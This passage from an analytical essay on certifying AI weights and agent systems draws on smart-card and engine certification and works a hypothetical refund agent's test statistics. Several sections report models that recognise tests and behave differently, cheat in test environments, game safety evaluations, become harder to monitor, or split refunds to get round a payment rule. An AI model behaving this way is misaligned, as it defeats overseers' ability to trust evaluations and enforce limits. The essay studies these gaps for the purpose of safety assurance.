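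Having the chip did not always mean having a weak key. Nemec and colleagues found that 55% of the keys of 130,152 randomly chosen Estonian citizens were vulnerable, but none of the 30,471 keys they sampled from the country's mobile identity service were. Some of the keys had been created outside the card, which avoided the flaw. Two products can therefore contain the same defective part and carry different risks, depending on whether they use the defective function. Similarly, an AI system can be safe if it never uses a dangerous skill in its weights, but a change to its configuration could make it unsafe.

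An Austrian company reported the problem in a memo sent to all EU members on 20 June 2017, but the Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in early September, shortly before local elections with online voting. The Estonian authority says that both the official channels and the vendors failed to alert it, and that the researchers' information allowed it to act.

Janovsky and colleagues examined why the memo was not enough. It named the company that assembled the Austrian product instead of the chip's manufacturer. References in the certificates led from that product to two certified chips, and from those chips to over a hundred other certificates. Estonia's was not among them, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, somebody had to notice the shared library and search for that. A search for the library's version number on the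 official website found 32 certificates, while the researchers' software identified 16 vulnerable ones and 119 others that referred to those 16.

anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began to replace their digital certificates, and that officials had found no evidence of misuse. Owners could update their cards from home. The cards also contained other cryptographic libraries that could take over, and the Estonian authority says the damage would have been much worse without them.

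The corresponding risk for AI is a flaw that two models inherit from the same parent weights or training data. A company might fine-tune one model on insecure code and then use its outputs to train another. The two models would have different hashes and neither certificate would mention the other model, so an alert that listed only the first hash would miss the second model. Certificates for weights should therefore list known parents and major training datasets, so that investigators can search for models that share them.

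### Can anyone write a limit for weights?

Operating limits work for engines because a few measurable quantities, such as temperature and rotation speed, describe most of what matters about an engine's condition. An engine that runs safely at 90% and 100% of its permitted speed will also normally run safely at speeds in between.

A certificate can also set numerical ranges for some of a model's settings, such as temperature, top_p, input length and token budget, and a program can enforce them. The token budget is most like an engine limit, because capability on long tasks depends on it. No model finished the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a developer that hosts the weights and stops every task at 10 million reduces what its customers can do with the model. But a user might split an attack into several tasks, and later models may need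 fewer tokens.

No such number describes the text that enters the model. When old instructions returned to Grok's input in July 2025, every numerical setting could have stayed within its permitted range. Two nearly identical prompts can produce very different behaviour, so a tester cannot assume that a prompt between two safe ones is safe. The best substitute is a limit on who controls the text, such as a fixed system prompt and a closed document store. This is closer to a Common Criteria assumption than to an engine limit. Like the assumption about friendly Windows users, it can be true in the laboratory but false in many places where people use the product.

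An engine rating guarantees a minimum thrust, because an aircraft needs at least that much, whereas a certificate that weights lack a dangerous capability guarantees a maximum level of capability. One advantage of weights is that every copy of a file is identical, while engines vary.

A refusal rate, however, can work like an engine rating. In Lee and colleagues' adaptive tests, GPT-5.5 gave harmful help 2% of the time on its own and up to 60% of the time inside a scaffold. The published figure would be 60% under the engine rule of quoting the weakest result. A system builder could plan around that figure more safely than around 2%, although the rate might be higher in an untested scaffold.

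### What an installation manual for weights would contain

No regulator yet requires such a manual. The EU's minimum documentation for general-purpose models includes some of the same information, but the engine rules suggest a fuller list.

| Engine manual | Equivalent for weights | How the system builder could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment points and greatest load | Hash, precision, serving software, longest tested input | Compare the hash and reject longer inputs |
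| Connections to the aircraft | Format that separates instructions from users' text, and format of tool requests | Run a set of reference prompts and compare the results |
| Reliability of outside components | Share of harmful outputs that filters must catch, and actions that need human approval | Test the filters on realistic conversations |
| Instruments, with accuracy and speed | What to log, and how accurately and quickly monitoring must detect a fault | Plant known faults and time the alerts |
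| Operating limits | Ranges for sampling and token budget, permitted tools, number of agents, whether fine-tuning is allowed | Inspect the scaffold's settings |
| Ratings | Worst result in any tested scaffold, with the number of trials | Repeat a short test in the builder's own scaffold |
| Instructions for upkeep | Tests to repeat after each change, and where to report faults | Keep dated records |

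The entry on outside components may be the most useful. Suppose the weights produce a harmful answer in 2% of risky conversations, and the certificate relies on a filter that catches 90% of those answers. The system then gives a harmful answer in 0.02 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2%, of risky conversations. If a builder installs a filter that catches only 60%, the rate rises to 0.8%, four times as high, although the weights are the same. If the manual required a 90% catch rate, the builder would know that the original result no longer applies.

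Monitoring speed matters for agents that act. If the shop's refund agent can make five payments a minute and an alert takes ten minutes, up to 50 wrong payments can go out first, costing at most 1,000 dollars under the 20-dollar limit. The manual could require an alert within two minutes, or a lower payment limit if the monitor is slower.

The assembled system must still be tested even if there is a manual, just as an aircraft maker must still get an engine's installation approved. The second laboratory could use the manual to see which conditions the first had relied on, and check those before spending money on anything else. Many people who download published weights will never read the manual, and nothing in the weights can make them follow it.

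## Drafting a certificate that covers both weights and system

Suppose a developer in state A hosts a modest language model called Heron, and a software company, also in A, has built a refund agent on it for shops in state B. Under B's payment rule, an agent may refund at most 20 dollars in total on an order, and only within 30 days of purchase, unless an employee approves more. A's regulator wants B to accept its finding that the agent rarely breaks this rule, so that B does not have to repeat the tests.

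The two regulators agree to define "rarely" as fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. They count any conversation in which the model requests a payment that breaks the rule, even if the scaffold blocks it. A program can find these violations by comparing each payment request with the order record, so nobody has to read transcripts.

This is a tendency claim, so it belongs to a deployed system. B also wants to know what else Heron could do if somebody misused it, which is a question about the weights. The draft therefore has two parts.

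### The weights part

A's laboratory completes this part first, because other products built on Heron can reuse it.

| Entry | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Hashes of four fine-tuned files, for shops that sell food, clothes, electronics and furniture, and of the base file; known parent models and main training datasets |
| Serving settings | 8 bits per number; named server software and version; temperature 0.7, top_p 0.95, top_k 64; inputs of up to 60,000 tokens; 200 reference prompts with their expected results |
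| Capability | Longest hacking horizon found: 1 hour, with three scaffolds and 50 million tokens per attempt; 18 hours after the safety margin, against a limit of 40 |
| Bare-model reference | Share of conversations in which the model, without tools, wrote out a payment order that broke the rule |
| Conditions of use | Only the developer hosts the files; every payment request goes through a program that enforces the limit; the operator logs all text that reaches the model |
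| End date | Six months after the tests |

Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the base model's results next to the agent's, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness was already in the model or came from the harness. This bare-model reference also gives investigators somewhere to start if the agent fails later, but it is not an assurance about the agent.

The conditions of use work like an engine's installation manual. If the software company removes the payment program, the weights part of the certificate remains true, but the company can no longer rely on that part for its product. The laboratory also sends its worst findings confidentially to whoever tests the agent, as laboratories do in the composite evaluation of smart cards.

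### The system part

| Element | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fixed payment rules and one of four approved texts, with blanks for the shop's name and opening hours | Any other text before the customer's message |
| Tools | Five listed sets, made up of order lookup, return labels, email and refunds | Web search, and any other way to move money |
| Documents | Three frozen stores of policies and manuals, each with a hash | Files that suppliers or customers upload |
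| Scaffold | One named version; one agent per conversation; at most 40 messages | Notes kept between conversations; agents that share a log |
| Safeguards | A running total of refunds for each order; employee approval above 20 dollars; at most five conversations per order; an alert within two minutes of a forbidden request | Running with any of these switched off |
| Use | Shop refunds in the two languages tested | Loans, insurance claims and other languages |

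Most of the exclusions are based on known failures. Harmless documents weakened refusals in several models, agents copied cheating from a shared record, and the same agent behaved differently in different languages. The laboratory has no evidence that Heron would fail in these ways, but it has not tested for them.

### How many runs one configuration needs

If an agent breaks the rule in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent test conversations contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

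p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs the bound is 0.0998%, just inside the limit. Other fields have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation. It also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since the bound is only the highest rate that fits the evidence.

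AI developers also report failure rates of zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to write more secure code and found that 2,000 runs typically contained no failures, either before or after the training. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that the training had made failures rarer. Because a sample without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, a certificate should give the number of runs and the bound on the rate, never just "0%".

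A rule that allows no failures can also reject good agents. If Heron's true rate were 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. The laboratory can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows a few failures. With up to five failures in 10,600 runs, the upper bound is still below 0.1%, and an agent with a true rate of 0.01% would pass 99.9% of the time.

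The laboratory has to choose its rule before it starts. Suppose it began with 3,000 runs, extended the test to 4,750 if there was one failure, and then to 6,300 if there were two. Each of those results would be acceptable if the test length had been fixed in advance. But an agent exactly at the limit would pass at one of the three stages about 9% of the time, not 5%, because it would have three chances to pass.

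A tester who wants to check the results continuously can use a bet instead. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the statement that the violation rate is at least u, choosing a bet size λ between 0 and 1. A clean run multiplies the stake by 1 + λu, and a violation multiplies it by 1 + λ(u − 1). If the rate is u or more, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check the stake after every run and stop when it reaches 20. With u at 0.1% and λ at 0.5, this takes about 6,000 clean runs, or 7,400 if there is one violation, which is roughly twice as many runs as the fixed test needs.

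*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a more refined version of this bet to bound a different number, the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers of the refund agent need this bound too. If they caught the agent splitting a 50-dollar refund into three payments, they might add a running total to stop that, but they would still want to know how likely the agent is to find another way round the rule. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator corrected for repeated checking.

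All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of conversations the agent will meet. If the laboratory writes 100 scripts and runs each one 30 times, and the agent nearly always responds to a script in the same way, it has about 100 independent cases, and the bound is about 3%, not 0.1%. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a test mix that differs from real use, but only if the tester knows how it differs. The regulators therefore use 10,600 different past conversations from B's shops, which B selects at random.

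### Two hundred and forty configurations

Four prompts, five tool sets, three document stores and four fine-tuned files make 240 configurations. Testing them all at 3,000 runs each would take 720,000 runs. The laboratory could instead test 59 configurations chosen at random, which would take 177,000 runs. If more than 5% of the 240 would fail the test, the chance that all 59 pass is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 pass, B can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the configurations would pass. The confidence is slightly higher because there are only 240 configurations.

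Nuclear engineers have used the same number since the early 1990s, when a German safety institute introduced Wilks' formula to the field, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the formula as a common way to judge the uncertainty of computer simulations from as few as 59 runs.

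The remaining 5% matters because it can include unsafe configurations. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a hypothetical device with 2,500 possible states, of which one in 100 clearly breaks the safety limit. Fifty-nine random draws would miss all of these 55% of the time. In Heron's case, up to 12 of the 240 configurations could be bad even if every sampled one passed, and most of the shops could choose one of those 12. A larger sample would help, but 95% confidence about 99% of the configurations takes 299 draws, more than the 240 on the list.

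The result also depends on who draws the sample. If 24 of the 240 configurations were bad, a random sample would almost certainly include one, but a sample that A picked from the other 216 would always pass. This could happen without any dishonesty by A, because the software company will naturally offer the configurations it has worked on most. To prevent this, A first sends B the hashes of all 240 configurations. Each state then chooses a secret number and sends the other state a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the states reveal their numbers and use the sum to seed the random draw, so neither state can steer it.

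Random sampling covers only the configurations that existed when the sample was drawn. If the company adds a sixth tool set next month, it creates 48 new configurations that could not have been sampled, so the 59 passes are not evidence about them.

Combining the two kinds of sampling also makes it harder for an agent with a low failure rate to pass. If every configuration had a true rate of 0.01%, about a quarter of them would show a failure in 3,000 runs, and there would be practically no chance that all 59 would show none. The laboratory therefore has to use the longer test, which allows up to five failures in 10,600 runs and gives such an agent about a 95% chance of passing all 59 tests. This brings the total to 625,400 runs.

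A chooses to shorten the list of permitted configurations, which takes almost the same effort. With only the clothes-shop version of Heron, there are 60 configurations, and testing all of them takes 636,000 runs. B gets a result for each one, although a configuration exactly at the limit would still have a 5% chance of passing. The other three fine-tuned files stay in the weights part of the certificate, and their system tests will come later.

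Reichherzer and colleagues may have found a way to reduce the number of runs those later tests need. They shift a fine-tuned model's token scores back toward the original model's and past them, until failures become common. They then measure the failure rate and calculate what it would be without the shift. Of 41 such estimates, each from about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method needs the token probabilities of both models, which A's laboratory has. But they tested it on code writing, and a factor of three is too coarse for a limit of 0.1%. The laboratory could still use it to choose which file to test first.

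### Rules for changes

Lee and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the base model, system instructions, tools or orchestration logic change. Following that advice literally would require the company to retest every week, so the draft sorts changes by how much of the evidence they undermine.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| A new base model | Both parts lapse |
| The weights leak, or the developer publishes them | The conditions of use fail, so both parts lapse until A reassesses them |
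| A new tool that can move money, or a higher refund limit | The system part lapses |
| Agents that keep notes or work in teams | The system part lapses |
| A new use, such as loans | The system part lapses |
| A new fine-tuned file from the listed base | The weights part stays if its tests allowed for that much training; all configurations with the new file need testing |
| A new prompt, document store or harmless tool set | Re-test of the configurations that include it |
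| A new scaffold version, server software or precision | Reference prompts and a short comparison with the certified version; a full test if they differ |
| A new language | Re-test in that language |
| A different file format with identical outputs | Notice only |
| The shop's name or opening hours in the approved blanks | Notice only |
| An extra approval step by an employee | Notice only |

Partial re-tests can be large. A fifth prompt adds 15 configurations, which need 159,000 runs, and a fourth document store adds 20, which need 212,000. A second fine-tuned file adds 60, as many as the original certificate covered, so the company would save only the tests of the weights. The company therefore has a reason to collect small changes and submit them together.

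The rules need an exception for urgent repairs, because otherwise the company would have an incentive to leave security holes open. If the company finds one in its scaffold, it should be able to fix the hole at once, tell both regulators, and cut the refund limit to 5 dollars until the comparison is complete.

The company may also change something without knowing it, as xAI apparently did with Grok. The draft therefore requires the scaffold to hash the prompt, tool list and documents with every request, and to stop payments if the hash is not on the certified list.

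### What neither part covers

A model may behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

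It is harder to tell which way this shifts the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice calls the results very tentative.

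*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap at OpenAI, where all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was supposedly measuring changed the results a lot, and a correct objective moved them in the opposite direction from a wrong one. This may explain the Fable result, since the added line also hinted at what the test was about.

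The 0.1% bound applies to Heron in the laboratory, and the rate in B's shops could be higher or lower. If a gap as large as Fable's worked against B, the true rate could be about 0.5%. With the payment rule, the scaffold can count forbidden requests in real use as easily as in a test. At 10,000 conversations a day, an agent at the limit would make about 10 forbidden requests a day and would exceed 20 by chance only about once in 600 days, while an agent at 0.5% would make about 50 a day. B should ask for the daily count from the first day of sale. This check would not work for a harm that no program can recognise, such as bad medical advice.

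Long runs are a second gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks had exposed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. Its models were also worse at remembering instructions over long runs until OpenAI trained them to do better. A model could forget a payment rule given at the start of the input in the same way. The draft therefore limits conversations to 40 messages, and the certificate gives B no information about an agent that works for hours.

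A bound per conversation is also a poor measure of the risk from a determined customer. A customer who opened 1,000 conversations with an agent at that bound would have a 63% chance of at least one forbidden request. The limit of five conversations per order cuts that chance to about 0.5% if the customer has only one order.

Whether progress carries over from failed attempts also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of dangerous tasks that an agent has to complete in steps. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent has failed all ten tests of each. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169. If the agent keeps each step it has passed, the answer is only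 10. The draft's ban on notes between conversations keeps the agent nearer the first case, but a customer can still remember which wording nearly worked, and no rule about the scaffold can prevent that.

Their calculation also assumes that success rates measured in prepared test situations are at least as high as those in deployment, which the test cannot confirm. The capability entry in Heron's weights part depends on the same assumption.

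Finally, somebody has to check that the shops are running the system the certificate describes. Protected chips could eventually prove this, and MIRI points out that they could also reveal when a developer has submitted a weaker model for testing.

B can check this agent more cheaply by drawing 59 requests at random from the company's logs and having an inspector confirm the hashes of the weights, prompt, tools and documents for each. If 5% or more of the logged requests had used anything else, the inspector would have at least a 95% chance of finding one. A dishonest company could leave those requests out of the log, but the payment provider would still have a record of any refunds, so B can compare the number of refunds in the log with the number the provider processed.

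### One part or two

By a rough estimate, testing the weights part could cost more than testing the system part, although it takes far fewer runs. If each test conversation costs 5 cents, the 636,000 runs for the system part cost $31,800. The weights part takes 1,500 attempts, from 100 hacking tasks, three scaffolds and five attempts at each combination. AISI's most expensive attempts with 50 million tokens cost just under $60 each, so the total could reach about $90,000. Neither figure includes staff or the simulated shop.

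| | Weights only | System only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing cost | Up to 90,000 dollars | About 32,000 dollars | Up to 122,000 dollars for the first product, about 32,000 for each later one of the same size |
| What B sees | Hashes, serving settings, capability results | Hashes, permitted prompts, tools and documents, violation counts | All of these; the worst findings stay between the laboratories |
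| What A's laboratory sees | The model without its filters | The company's prompts, documents and logs | Both |
| What B may conclude about the payment rule | Almost nothing; the bare-model rate is a first guess | Under test conditions, each listed configuration breaks it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations | The same |
| What B may conclude about misuse of the model | The hacking horizon is below the limit until the end date | Nothing beyond the agent itself | The same as for weights only |
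| What happens when the company changes a prompt | Nothing | Re-test | Re-test of the system part only |

For the payment rule alone, B could do without the weights part, except for the fingerprint and serving settings, which the system part would need anyway. If B required the full weights part, a company that sells one refund agent and hosts a weak model would pay mostly for information that B's shops never asked for.

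The calculation changes when many products share the weights. If ten companies in A build agents of this size on Heron, one weights part and ten system parts cost about 408,000 dollars. If each company paid for both sets of tests, they would spend 1.2 million dollars in total. The shared part also lets B respond quickly if a laboratory finds that a better scaffold takes Heron over the hacking limit, because B can look up the hash and contact all ten companies the same day. With ten separate system certificates, B could do this only if each one listed the same hash in a searchable form.
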